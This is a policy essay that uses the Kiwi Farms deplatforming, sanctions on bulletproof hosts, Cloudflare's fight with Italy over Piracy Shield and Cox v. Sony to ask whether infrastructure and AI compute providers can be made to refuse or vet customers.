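The most active 9% of users had written about 80% of the posts, and half of this group kept posting. Only 13% of the less active users did. The 13% figure probably exaggerates the losses, because the less active group includes everyone who had posted even once since 2013, and many of them must have left years earlier. The forum also gained about 1,500 newcomers. For their first two weeks, software that scores text for toxicity gave their posts much higher scores than existing members' posts.

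The researchers had no data on harassment outside the forum, so nobody knows whether harassment of victims fell by half. They conclude that the campaign may have succeeded if the aim was to hurt the forum, but clearly failed if the aim was to get rid of it.

### Why the forum survived

Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery largely to the forum's owner, who was competent, persistent and in control of all the content. A social network can permanently delete a group's posts, but the owner of an independent forum can restore everything from a backup. The Kiwi Farms owner eventually hosted the forum at a company he had founded.

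His opponents lost interest much sooner. Tweets from the campaign peaked at nearly 900 a day in late August and had almost stopped within about a month. Clara Sorrenti, who started the campaign, wrote that Kiwi Farms was dead and that she was moving on to the next one.

The researchers think taking a site down works better when the police can also arrest whoever maintains it, as they did with the online drug market Silk Road. That may not have been possible with Kiwi Farms, because its owner publicly condemned its members' crimes. The researchers also doubt that a government could have done better with court orders. It would have had to assess the effect of each order before returning to court for the next, so its responses would have taken months instead of hours.

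This last argument assumes that a government would pursue providers one at a time. A rule that applied to every provider would not need a new order at each step or depend on campaigners' attention, though it would still not reach providers in other countries. Later events suggest that sustained pressure can do more than the 2022 figures imply. Between May and July 2023, after further attacks and interruptions, Kiwi Farms moved mainly to the dark web, which people can reach only with special software. The site was unstable at first when it returned to the ordinary web that July.

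### Hosts that advertise refusal

Kiwi Farms had to search for companies that would tolerate it, but criminals can go straight to bulletproof hosts. Agencies from six countries, led by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued joint guidance on these hosts in November 2025. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), as the guidance is titled, defines a bulletproof host as an infrastructure provider that knowingly and intentionally markets and leases its infrastructure to cybercriminals. This definition excludes a company like Cloudflare, which protects some terrible sites but accepts that it must obey valid legal orders.

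Virtualine offered on cybercrime forums to host "all illegal/black hat activities" and boasted that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists", according to *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026). It claimed to ban terrorism and child abuse material, but US prosecutors allege that it did not enforce the ban. In January 2026, authorities in three countries complained about a forum that sold sexual images of children, and Virtualine did not cut the forum off. In October the FBI seized Virtualine's main domain. The company also lost most of its servers in the operation, according to *Выведен из строя знаменитый «пуленепробиваемый» хостинг. Домен изъят ФБР* (CNews, 2026).

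The United States, Britain and Australia have mostly used sanctions against such hosts, because many of the operators live in Russia, where those countries' police cannot arrest them. Sanctions forbid companies in the sanctioning country to do business with the host, so they work through the host's suppliers, such as banks, data centres and the larger networks that connect it to the internet.

In February 2025 the three governments sanctioned Zservers, a Russian company that they accused of supplying servers to the ransomware group LockBit. LockBit locked victims' files until they paid, and had extracted more than $120 million from thousands of victims, according to the Associated Press (2025). Britain also sanctioned six Zservers employees and a related company, XHOST (FCDO, 2025).

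The United States sanctioned Aeza, another Russian host, in July 2025, and there is much more evidence of what happened next. Recorded Future (2025), a company that tracks online threats, found that Aeza began reorganising within 24 hours and remained a prominent source of malicious activity all year. Russia had already arrested Aeza's two co-founders in April, on charges connected with an online drug market.

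Aeza survived partly because a German company, aurologic, kept connecting it to the internet. Aeza had turned to aurologic in 2024 after a British supplier ended its contract. By November 2025, aurologic carried about half of Aeza's network and also supplied Virtualine. Aurologic's chief executive argued that Aeza Group was not a contractual customer, that there was little abuse and that aurologic complied with German law. Recorded Future concludes that neutrality has become "a rationale for inaction" among companies in this position.

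The German company may well have acted legally. After the American, British and Australian measures, the investigative outlet VSquare reported that Europe had not yet acted against Aeza, which denied the allegations and said it met all legal requirements. The EU did sanction a different host, Stark Industries, in 2025. Press reports gave its owners about 12 days' warning, and the business continued under new names, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025).

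In November 2025, the US government added Smart Digital Ideas and Hypercore, two companies it linked to Aeza, to its sanctions list (Federal Register, 2025). But Qurium's *Sanctioned, Still Connected* traced the network again in 2026 and found it still running despite the sanctions. It had about 6,400 internet addresses in late 2022. By September 2026, Aeza and a linked company used more than 137,000, according to Antipov's *Семь бед — один ребрендинг* (2026). Some of that growth came before the sanctions, and Qurium did not show that criminals use all the addresses or that attacks have increased.

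The UK and its allies sanctioned Media Land next, on 19 November 2025. The National Crime Agency predicted in *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025) that the sanctions would "inhibit" criminals' ability to plan and profit from attacks, but there is little public evidence so far either way. In July 2026 a US court unsealed an indictment of three Russians and two companies, including Media Land, over attacks that caused more than $62 million in losses, according to Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks*. Arrests are unlikely while the accused stay in Russia, according to Сизов's *США звинувачують російських «куленепробивних» веб-хостерів у кібератаках* (2026).

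In guidance published on the same day as the Media Land sanctions, CISA and its partners ask internet access companies to take voluntary measures against bulletproof hosts. The companies should verify new customers' identity and bank details to make it harder for these hosts to rent from them. They should also agree on a code of conduct and write it into their contracts with one another. If a network keeps serving abusive customers, they could block the harmful addresses for 90 days at a time until the network removes those customers. The agencies warn against blocking whole networks, because bulletproof hosts often resell capacity from legitimate companies whose other customers would be blocked too.

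The agencies expect some criminals to carry on, and hope to push them towards legitimate providers, which answer complaints and obey takedown requests. A customer's move can therefore count as a success if the new host cooperates with the police.

### Whether AI compute could support such a market

A customer that loses its host can easily find another if it needs only a few machines of a kind that many companies can supply. That makes a forum very easy to rehost and a large training run very hard. Running a model that someone has already released is much closer to hosting a forum.

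| | Forum | Running a released model | Training run of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | A few ordinary servers | One server with eight H100 chips | 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days |
| Power | A few kilowatts at most | About 10 kilowatts | About 77 megawatts, before cooling |
| Rental cost | Perhaps hundreds of dollars a month | About $12,000 a month | More than $250 million in total |
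| Possible suppliers | Thousands of hosts, or the owner | Most companies that rent out AI chips, or the user | The largest cloud companies and neoclouds, and a few others |

The training figures use Heim and colleagues' estimate of the chips needed, and both AI columns assume each chip costs two dollars an hour. The released model in the table has a trillion parameters, or weights, which is about the size of Kimi K2, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in 2025. Stored at four bits each, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight H100s.

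Newer chips reduce both requirements. Nvidia's B200 is a little over twice as fast as the H100 and has more than twice the memory. About 26,000 of them could do the same training run on roughly 47 megawatts, and four could hold the released model. A model with 30 billion parameters needs only 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card.

A criminal host for large training runs seems unlikely. 60,000 H100s at around $25,000 each would cost $1.5 billion, and the owner would also need a building, a large power connection and a steady supply of parts. Governments could pressure all of those suppliers. Aeza's network could carry on under other companies' names, but a new name would not hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town. Criminals could hardly pay for the service either, since the $120 million LockBit extracted from its victims would cover about half of one such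 run.

A customer with a quarter of a billion dollars to spend is more likely to be a company or a government, and it would look for a lawful host in a country without the rule. Aeza's relationship with aurologic is a better precedent than Virtualine, since aurologic could cite German law while American companies had to avoid Aeza. Chinese companies have already rented restricted chips abroad. A government could also build its own data centre and would then not need a provider's consent.

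Finding a host for a large training run is also getting easier. If growth has continued at the rate Epoch AI reports, the largest data centre at the end of 2026 has about 16 times the capacity of the largest in August 2024. More companies can therefore host a run of any fixed size, so each company's refusal matters less. A rule that covered only the largest runs would keep the number of possible hosts small, but it would miss dangerous models trained with less compute.

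For now, one provider's refusal could seriously delay a developer who needs tens of thousands of chips at once. Kiwi Farms replaced Cloudflare within two days of being blocked, but a large cluster takes much longer to arrange. To prevent the training run, the other companies with enough spare chips would also have to refuse, as DDoS-Guard did with Kiwi Farms. Delay also achieves less against a developer than it did against the forum, because a forum that loses half its users may do less harm every day afterwards, while a developer who finishes a dangerous model two months late still has the whole model.

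A provider that refuses to host a released model mostly just sends the customer elsewhere. The owner of Kiwi Farms could restore the forum because he had a backup, and everyone who has downloaded a model has a copy of it too. A user who loses one account can rent eight chips from another provider or run a smaller model at home. Refusal has more effect on someone who wants to run thousands of copies at once, since that takes many servers and a supplier might notice the order. Customer checks could still help the police trace people who rent from cooperative providers, as the six countries' agencies hope they will with ordinary hosting.

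Providers may also be most hesitant to refuse service when refusing would be most effective. Harica, a Greek organisation, issues the certificates that dark web sites use to prove their identity. In May 2023 it announced that it would revoke Kiwi Farms' certificates, citing concerns about harassment connected to suicides, and gave the forum three days to find another issuer. According to Vu and colleagues, Harica received threats, but it changed its mind because of a polite message pointing out that only one other organisation issued such certificates. The next day it postponed the decision while it waited for the police to investigate further. A cloud company with the only spare cluster large enough for a customer's training run would have a similar reason to wait for an official order.

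## Cloudflare's refusal of Italian blocking orders and its threat to leave

Cloudflare has often said that it would rather follow a legal order than decide whom to serve. In February 2025, Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, ordered it to stop helping people reach more than 15,000 pirate addresses. Cloudflare refused, arguing that the order was unlawful, and AGCOM fined it about €14.2 million. A few weeks before Italy hosted the Winter Olympics, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, threatened to remove the company's servers from the country. An Italian court upheld the fine in July 2026. Cloudflare said it would appeal again, and by early December it had not announced that it would leave Italy.

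### How Piracy Shield works

AGCOM launched a blocking platform called Piracy Shield in February 2024 to stop illegal streams of live sport. A football match is over in two hours, so a court order that arrives a week later is useless to whoever paid for the rights. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 49/25/CONS* (2025), the order against Cloudflare, describes a much faster procedure:

1. AGCOM finds that someone is streaming an event illegally and issues a precautionary order.
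2. When the same streams turn up elsewhere, the rights holder enters the new domain names and IP addresses (the numbers that locate machines on the internet) in the platform. It supplies evidence and declares, on its own responsibility, that the addresses serve only piracy.
3. The platform automatically passes the report to the providers.
4. The providers have at most 30 minutes to stop looking up the domain names and carrying traffic to the IP addresses.

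The duty falls on internet access companies, search engines and any other online service that helps make a pirate site accessible. In 2024 Italy amended the law to also name public DNS resolvers and virtual private networks (VPNs), wherever they are based. A VPN routes a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere.

A public authority makes the first decision, but private companies choose most of the addresses. According to heise online's *Cloudflare record fine*, the order against Cloudflare cites 23 earlier precautionary orders but lists more than 15,000 domain names and IP addresses.

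Mistakes are likely because thousands of unrelated websites can share one IP address. The law lets AGCOM block an IP address used "predominantly" for illegal activity, so some lawful sites may be blocked too. In *Standing up for the open Internet*, Cloudflare employees Nemeroff and Terrell list the worst cases. Piracy Shield cut Italians off from Google Drive for more than 12 hours and made tens of thousands of legitimate sites unreachable, including those of small businesses, charities that help women and children, and Ukrainian government sites for schools and research. They also cite a September 2025 University of Twente study, which found that the system routinely blocks legitimate sites for months at a time.

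The owner of a blocked site can complain only after the block. AGCOM can unblock an address after six months, or sooner if the rights holder asks and the piracy has stopped, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare faces €14.2 million fine from Italian regulator over piracy enforcement*. The rights holder that reported an address therefore has some control over when the block ends.

AGCOM commissioner Massimiliano Capitanio denies there is a serious problem. He told Biondi, in *Cloudflare shows it wants to stop piracy*, that about 60,000 blocking orders had led to only two complaints. AGCOM rejected one, and the other ended in a penalty for someone involved in piracy. The low number is some evidence in AGCOM's favour, especially since Cloudflare had encouraged its customers to complain. But a foreign charity may never learn that Italians cannot reach its site, and millions of people could notice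 the loss of Google Drive without complaining to a regulator. Another AGCOM commissioner, Elisa Giomi, has publicly disputed the claim that the system makes no mistakes, according to Libero 24x7's *Non è vero che non sbaglia*.

The system has still grown quickly. Providers had blocked about 65,000 domain names and 14,000 IP addresses by January 2026. By October, the totals had passed 121,000 and 20,000, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026).

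### The order, the refusal and the fine

AGCOM wrote to Cloudflare in March 2024 to ask who its legal representative was, and again in May to invite it to register with Piracy Shield. The regulator says Cloudflare answered neither letter. Nemeroff and Terrell say the company met AGCOM that year, explained the system's flaws and proposed better ways to cooperate. Capitanio agrees that they met but says Cloudflare never offered a practical alternative.

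On 18 February 2025, AGCOM ordered Cloudflare to block every address on an attached list and to report within seven days what it had done. Rights holders had reported all the addresses in the previous six months. Cloudflare challenged the order in the regional administrative court in Rome in March and did not block the addresses.

The dispute is mainly about 1.1.1.1, Cloudflare's free public DNS resolver. Italians could bypass their internet providers' blocks by switching to it, so Cloudflare's refusal made those blocks less effective. When AGCOM tested the resolver in May and October 2025, the addresses on AGCOM's list still worked.

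AGCOM's council voted for the fine on 29 December 2025 and announced it on 8 January 2026. Giomi was the only commissioner to vote against it, according to Piracy Monitor's *Italy*. The fine of €14,247,698.56 was 1% of Cloudflare's worldwide revenue in 2024. AGCOM could have fined the company up to 2%, but took into account that this was its first penalty under the law.

Cloudflare argues that the 2% limit applies to revenue in Italy, which would have capped the fine at about €140,000. AGCOM used worldwide revenue because the American parent company had committed the violation and because its global network makes the service work. European privacy law also bases its largest fines on worldwide revenue.

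Prince also called the fine retaliation. On 23 December, six days before the vote, the administrative court had ordered AGCOM to give Cloudflare the records behind the blocking orders. AGCOM later offered to let the company inspect some of them under supervision at the regulator's premises in Naples. The timing looks suspicious, but AGCOM had served its formal notice of violation in June and Cloudflare had submitted its defence in July, so a decision around the end of the year would have been unsurprising even without the court's ruling.

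### Neutrality, technical harm and due process

AGCOM argues that Cloudflare is not neutral because it gives pirates much more than a connection. Cloudflare appears as a provider in about 70% of the regulator's online copyright cases. It hides where a site is really hosted and speeds up delivery, and its DNS resolver lets users get around other companies' blocks. TorrentFreak's *Italy Fines Cloudflare €14 Million for Refusing to Block Pirate Sites* reports that AGCOM considers Cloudflare's cooperation "essential" for enforcing the law. In a separate case, a Rome court had already held that hiding a pirate site's host amounted to helping the pirates. American courts took up a similar question about internet access companies in Cox v. Sony.

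Cloudflare replied that it does not control what its customers publish, and that a pirate site would stay online if Cloudflare dropped it. That is correct, but it does not answer the complaint about 1.1.1.1, Cloudflare's DNS resolver, because the reason for blocking a lookup is that the site is still online.

Cloudflare argued that checking each of the roughly 200 billion queries its resolver handles a day against a blocklist would slow the service for everyone. AGCOM answered that a company with Cloudflare's expertise could manage it. The regulator seems to be right, because Cloudflare already offers free versions of its resolver that block malware and adult sites. Blocking some names only for users in Italy would take extra work, but it is possible. Cloudflare also told the court that it could not comply because it was not registered with Piracy Shield and so could not see the addresses.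 This was a weak argument, since Cloudflare had declined to register and AGCOM had attached a list to the order.

Cloudflare has a stronger case on due process. No independent body checks a new address before it is blocked, and the 30-minute deadline leaves providers no time to question a report. Nemeroff and Terrell add that the platform was donated by an arm of the law firm that represents Serie A, Italy's top football league and one of the system's main beneficiaries. The European Commission criticised the lack of oversight in a June 2025 letter, after Cloudflare and a trade association complained.

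Prince's claim that Italy wanted the sites blocked globally is harder to support, because the order does not mention any territory. It tells Cloudflare to stop looking up the sites' names and routing their traffic, "or in any case" to take whatever measures would keep the content from end users. An Italian regulator would probably have accepted blocks that worked only in Italy. But the law covers resolvers wherever they are and sets no geographical limit on the block, which makes Cloudflare's fear more understandable.

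Cloudflare has been more flexible in France, where the broadcaster Canal+ obtained orders against pirate sports sites. It blocks the sites through its content delivery network but not through its 1.1.1.1 resolver. In October 2026 the Paris Judicial Court accepted this approach and rejected Canal+'s request for penalties, according to Slashdot's *Cloudflare Keeps 1.1.1.1 Out of Piracy Blocking, Escapes Penalties In France* (2026). Cloudflare's outright refusal in Italy has so far led to a fine and a defeat in court. The French compromise might not have satisfied AGCOM, however, because it tested the resolver itself.

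### The threat and what became of it

On the day AGCOM announced the fine, Prince wrote on X that Cloudflare would fight it and was considering four other steps:

- ending the free security services, worth millions of dollars, that it was providing to the Milano-Cortina Olympics;
- ending free security services for all users in Italy;
- removing its servers from Italian cities;
- cancelling plans for an Italian office and any other investment in the country.

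Prince said he would take the dispute to US officials in Washington and to the International Olympic Committee. In *Prince (Cloudflare): 'This law can make us leave Italy'*, an interview with Biondi, he said Cloudflare would leave if the fine stood. He thought leaving would hurt hundreds of thousands of Italian organisations that use its free services, including hospitals and public bodies. Capitanio called leaving "counterproductive" and said that Google, by contrast, was cooperating.

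Prince's four steps did not include cutting off paying customers. Cloudflare could have taken all of them and still sold its services to Italian companies from machines in France or Switzerland. Those companies' websites might have loaded a little more slowly, but most of the harm would have fallen on people who paid Cloudflare nothing.

Cloudflare was still protecting the Olympics when they opened on 6 February 2026, according to a Corriere della Sera headline from that day listed in Cloudflare's *Recent news* (2026). The company had given up its most urgent threat, to stop protecting the Games, or had never meant to carry it out, while AGCOM had not withdrawn the fine. Dropping the Games would have been risky for a security company, because if hackers had then disrupted the event, future customers would have had reason to ask whether Cloudflare might abandon them in a dispute.

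Cloudflare appealed against the fine on 8 March. The court in Rome rejected both of its challenges in July, according to Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM*. The court accepted none of Cloudflare's five reasons for annulling the order or its eleven for annulling the fine. Cloudflare had argued, for example, that Portugal was the proper country to regulate it, because its European legal seat is there, and that AGCOM had not checked whether the rights holders' reports were reliable.

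The next day Cloudflare called the ruling "deeply disappointing" and promised to appeal, this time to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. Its statement, carried by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*, said it would keep raising the matter with European policymakers but did not mention leaving Italy. Prince had made departure conditional on the fine standing, and the last court has not ruled, so the threat is still technically open. But Cloudflare's conduct since January suggests that it intends to stay and litigate.

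### Companies that did leave

Cisco, the American network equipment maker, went further than Cloudflare by withdrawing OpenDNS, its free DNS resolver, from three countries. In 2024 a Paris court ordered Cisco, Google and Cloudflare to block more than 100 pirate sports domains at Canal+'s request. On 28 June Cisco responded by cutting off OpenDNS for users in France, and it did the same in Portugal because of an order there. In April 2025 a Belgian court issued a similar order, with penalties of up to €100,000 a day, and Cisco suspended the service in Belgium too. It did not set a date for restoring the service in France or Belgium.

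These withdrawals were real but small, since OpenDNS brings in little money directly and Cisco kept selling its other products in all three countries. Cisco also had to stop serving OpenDNS users in France, because moving its servers abroad would not have met an order to block the sites for people there.

Another resolver, the Swiss non-profit Quad9, is now leaving France, according to Komaitis (2026) in *Europe Is Turning Internet Infrastructure Into a Weapon*. Quad9 has less money than Cisco for lawyers or for building a separate filter for each country, and it loses no sales by leaving.

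India's dispute is a closer comparison with AI rules because it was about identifying customers. In April 2022 the country's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, told VPN companies, data centres and cloud providers to record each customer's verified name, address and contact details, why the customer was renting the service, and, if the customer was a company, who owned it. They had to keep the records for at least five years. A minister said that VPN companies unwilling to follow the rules were free to pull out.

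Several VPN companies removed their servers from India rather than keep the customer records it required. ExpressVPN did so at the start of June 2022, and Surfshark and NordVPN followed before the original deadline at the end of the month. India postponed the requirement until late September but kept it, and did not get the companies' records. The companies lost very little by leaving. ExpressVPN continued to offer its users Indian IP addresses through machines in Singapore and Britain, so a customer could appear to be in India.

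The cloud companies, which were subject to the same rule, stayed. Amazon Web Services opened a second group of Indian data centres, in Hyderabad, in November 2022, about two months after the rule took effect. In May 2023 it said it would invest another $12.7 billion there by 2030. Industry groups had objected to parts of the rule, especially a six-hour deadline for reporting security incidents, but the large cloud companies did not leave over the customer records. There is little public evidence of how thoroughly they have kept these records.

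| Company | What it was asked to do | What it withdrew | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco (OpenDNS) | Block pirate sites in France, Portugal and Belgium | The free resolver | Its other business in those countries |
| ExpressVPN, Surfshark, NordVPN | Record Indian customers' identities | Servers in India | Customers in India |
| Amazon Web Services | Record Indian customers' identities | Nothing | Its data centres, and it built more |
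| Cloudflare | Block pirate sites in Italy | Nothing so far | Its Italian servers and customers |

The VPN companies and Amazon differed partly because of what they sold. People pay for a VPN to keep their identity and browsing private, so recording customers' names for the government would have damaged the product. A business that rents servers from Amazon already gives its name and billing details, and further checks are mostly an inconvenience.

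### The arithmetic of a threat

Cloudflare's own figures make Prince's threat to leave plausible. If 2% of its Italian revenue is €140,000, it earns about €7 million a year in Italy, or 0.5% of its worldwide revenue. The fine therefore equalled about two years of Italian revenue. Prince told Biondi that it is rational for a company to leave a country that fines it more than it earns there.

The fine already imposed is not much of a reason, however, because Cloudflare would still owe it after leaving. Future fines matter more. The company has to compare three choices, and for each of them the yearly result is roughly:

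- obey: local profit − cost of blocking − cost of similar rules that follow elsewhere
- refuse and stay: local profit − future fines
- leave: − cost of moving

Suppose half of the €7 million is profit, and AGCOM fines Cloudflare another 1% of worldwide revenue every year. Cloudflare would then lose almost €11 million a year by refusing the blocking orders and staying in Italy. Leaving would cost much less, since its Italian servers are a small part of a network that covers more than 330 cities, and it could ship many of them elsewhere.

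But obeying may be better still. If ten engineers at €200,000 a year each could run the Italian blocks, Cloudflare would spend €2 million a year and keep a profit of €1.5 million. These numbers are illustrative, but on Italian figures alone, leaving would be cheaper than obeying only if the blocks were surprisingly expensive.

Cloudflare's resistance makes more sense given the risk of similar rules elsewhere. Its Italian revenue is so small that losing 0.5% of its revenue in the rest of the world would cancel it out. If Cloudflare built a filter for Italian football, it could face the same demand from film studios and less democratic governments, and it could no longer tell a court that filtering 1.1.1.1 was impracticable.

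An actual exit might discourage other countries from copying a rule, but Cisco's departure from France in June 2024 did not stop Italy from naming public resolvers in its own law within months, or the Belgian court from issuing its order the following spring. French courts have also continued to hear demands that resolvers block sites. Governments that want to protect sports broadcasters apparently do not mind losing a free resolver when most people use the one their internet provider supplies. Cloudflare's Olympic services were more valuable to Italy, which is probably why Prince put them first.

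Removing only its servers from Milan and Rome would not have ended Cloudflare's duty to block the sites either, because Italy's law applies to resolvers wherever they are. To escape that duty, Cloudflare would have had to stop answering queries from Italian users, as Cisco did in France. It would also have had to give up the €7 million if AGCOM pursued Cloudflare's other services.

### Compute providers with data centres to lose

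A large compute provider would face very different numbers. Take one with worldwide revenue of €100 billion, about the size of Amazon Web Services in 2024, which earns 3% of it in a country where it has spent €5 billion on data centres:

| | Cloudflare in Italy | Imagined compute provider |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide revenue | About €1.4 billion | €100 billion |
| Local revenue per year | About €7 million | €3 billion |
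| Fine of 1% of worldwide revenue | €14.2 million | €1 billion |
| Fine compared with a year's local revenue | About twice as large | One third |
| Local data centres | Little to lose | €5 billion |

If 30% of local revenue is profit, the provider makes €900 million a year in the country. An annual fine of €1 billion would exceed that, so the provider could not afford to refuse for long. Leaving would give up the same profit and much of the value of the data centres. Checking the few customers that rent enough chips for a very large training run might cost a few million euros. The provider would therefore have a strong reason to comply while lobbying or suing to change the rule.

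Obeying an order to cut off a major customer could cost a provider far more than checking identities. If one AI developer accounted for €2 billion of the provider's €3 billion in local revenue, the provider might prefer to risk a fine while it challenged the order in court. It would still have little reason to leave the country, because leaving would also lose it the other €1 billion.

Money already spent on a building should not by itself affect a company's decision whether to leave, because the company cannot get it back either way. The decision should depend on how much the building can still earn and how much of the equipment the company could sell or move. Chips often account for more than half the cost of an AI data centre, and a provider can ship them abroad if export controls allow it, but the building, cooling and power connection have to stay. A large connection can take years to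 obtain, so a provider that moved its chips might not have the power to run them.

A company has the most power over a government before it builds, when it can still choose another country, and much less afterwards. Economists call this an "obsolescing bargain". Compute providers therefore have more leverage when they threaten to cancel a planned data centre than when they threaten to close an existing one. Microsoft announced in October 2024 that it would spend €4.3 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure in Italy over two years. A government that had counted on an investment of that size might soften a rule to keep it, and a provider that cancelled could say that its plans had changed for commercial reasons. Prince's fourth threat was of this kind, but Cloudflare had only an office and some future investment to offer.

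Some compute providers can avoid a rule without making any threat. A model can be trained far from the customer, who can send the data once and collect the finished weights months later. If Italy required customer checks only for machines in Italy, an Italian developer could rent chips in Sweden from the same company, perhaps with cheaper electricity. The provider would then keep the customer without having to report to Italy. Customers such as hospitals and government offices are harder to move, because laws or contracts may require their data to stay in the country.

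A government could close this gap by applying the duty to every provider that serves its residents, as Italy did with DNS resolvers, but it would then have to punish companies with no local property. AGCOM's fine against Cloudflare may show how well that works, if the Council of State upholds it and the company still does not pay. Large cloud companies usually have data centres, offices and customers in any big European country, so a regulator there has something to seize. A small neocloud with one site in Norway could ignore the rule much more easily, or stop accepting customers from the country that made it.

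Market size also matters. A provider could leave a country that supplies 0.5% of its revenue with little harm to its business, but the European Union as a whole is too valuable to abandon, and an American cloud company could hardly leave the United States. If both required the same customer checks, a developer could not avoid them by moving a training run from Milan to Stockholm or Virginia. The developer would have to find enough chips outside both, from a provider that did not need to do business in either.

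## Cox v. Sony and the liability of providers for their customers

A government can make providers police their customers by holding them liable for what those customers do, without issuing orders of the kind Italy sent Cloudflare. A provider may drop suspicious customers because it fears having to pay for their wrongs, even if no official ever contacts it. An immunity removes that pressure, while a safe harbour with conditions keeps some of it.

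For about a decade, American record companies used copyright law to put this pressure on internet service providers. The Supreme Court removed most of that pressure on 25 March 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

### 163,000 notices and 32 disconnections

Cox sells internet access to millions of American homes and businesses. In 2013 and 2014, a monitoring company called MarkMonitor sent Cox more than 163,000 notices on behalf of Sony and other record labels. MarkMonitor searched for people sharing songs through BitTorrent, a system for copying files directly between users' computers. MarkMonitor could see a sharer's IP address, but only Cox could match the address to an account.

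The law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, describes Cox's response to infringement notices as a 13-strike policy that started with polite requests to stop and could end with Cox closing the account. In two years Cox closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement, about one for every 5,000 notices, and hundreds of thousands for nonpayment.

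The labels argued that Cox knowingly kept infringers to preserve its subscription revenue, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). Cox claimed that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringing activity, according to Stites & Harbison's *No Contributory Liability for Online Service Providers Merely for Providing Services*. If most people stop after a warning or two, few will reach the thirteenth strike. But Cox set the thirteen-strike limit itself, and it acted much sooner against customers who owed it money.

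The US Copyright Act does not specify when one person is liable for another's infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes two doctrines that judges developed to decide this. Contributory liability, as lower courts understood it before *Cox*, applied to anyone who knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. Vicarious liability applies to anyone who profits directly from an infringement and could have stopped it, even if they didn't know about it.

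In 1998 Congress added Section 512 to the Copyright Act, which gives providers a safe harbour from both. To qualify, a provider must have a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances" and must reasonably carry it out. A federal appeals court ruled in 2018, in an earlier case brought by the music company BMG, that Cox had not done this. Cox therefore had to fight Sony's lawsuit without the safe harbour.

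More than 50 labels sued Cox in 2018. The next year a jury in Virginia found it liable under both doctrines and awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, just under $100,000 each. The law allows $750 to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so the total could have been anywhere from about $7.5 million to $1.5 billion. With a range this wide, a provider cannot easily calculate how much policing is worthwhile.

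In 2024 the appeals court rejected vicarious liability because Cox earned the same flat monthly fee whether or not its customers infringed. The court upheld contributory liability and ordered a new trial on damages. Cox said the retrial could cost it up to $1.5 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *US Supreme Court Backs Cox in Fight Over Pirated Music* (2026).

### The new test and the safe harbour

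All nine Supreme Court justices ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways:

- Inducement: the provider encouraged infringement through specific acts. The file-sharing company Grokster lost on this ground in 2005 after it courted former users of Napster, a service notorious for pirated music.
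- A service tailored to infringement: the service has no substantial lawful use. Sony itself won on this point in 1984, when film studios sued over its Betamax video recorder, because people could also use the machine lawfully.

Cox did not become liable by continuing to serve customers it knew were infringing copyrights. It had discouraged infringement, though weakly, and internet access has many lawful uses.

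Ochoa objects that this treats a service like a product. Sony had no further dealings with a customer after selling a video recorder, whereas a provider has a continuing relationship that it can end when it learns what the customer is doing. *Getting Online Copyright Right* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2026) defends the ruling by pointing out that an electricity company is not an accomplice to its customers' piracy either. Ochoa's objection is stronger for compute providers, which can cut off a single account and know much more about a large customer than Cox knew about a household.

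Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept aiding and abetting as a third route to liability. In her view, a court may sometimes infer intent when a company goes ahead despite being substantially certain that a wrong will follow. Cox did not know enough to support that inference, because an infringement notice identified only a connection, and the infringer might have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some connections served hospitals, universities, military bases or smaller internet companies with thousands of users.

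Sotomayor also warned that the majority had made the Section 512 safe harbour obsolete, because internet providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability". They would have little reason to keep disconnecting repeat infringers for protection they no longer needed. The majority answered that Section 512 only creates defences to liability. Cotropia and Gibson agree, and add that Congress meant courts to go on developing the law outside the safe harbour. This reading of the statute is probably right, but it does not address Sotomayor's point about incentives.

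Within weeks of the ruling, the labels dropped their cases against Verizon and Altice, and film companies dropped one against RCN, a smaller provider, according to Van der Sar's *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*. RCN says the labels' separate case against it is the only one of its kind still active. KJK's *Supreme Court Ruling Makes Online Copyright Enforcement Harder for Rights Holders* (2026) predicts that some providers will now do the bare minimum about repeat infringers.

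Companies that store customers' files still have reasons to use the safe harbour. Ochoa notes that they may be vicariously liable, or directly liable as infringers, and neither depends on intent. A cloud company may also be more exposed to vicarious liability than Cox was, because it usually charges by the hour and earns more when a customer rents more machines to process pirated books. But the copyright owner would probably have to show that the extra money came from the infringement itself. The appeals court in Cox was not persuaded by evidence that the most frequently reported customers paid higher fees for using more data.

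Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes how district courts have begun to test the limits of the ruling. Authors accuse Nvidia of giving customers scripts built to download a dataset containing pirated books. The judge let their claim proceed because scripts with no other purpose could count as a tailored service, even if the larger AI toolkit had many lawful uses. A photographer's case against X also survived. He alleged that the company had ignored more than 100 notices, which the judge contrasted with Cox's attempts to discourage infringement. Neither court has decided whether the allegations are true.

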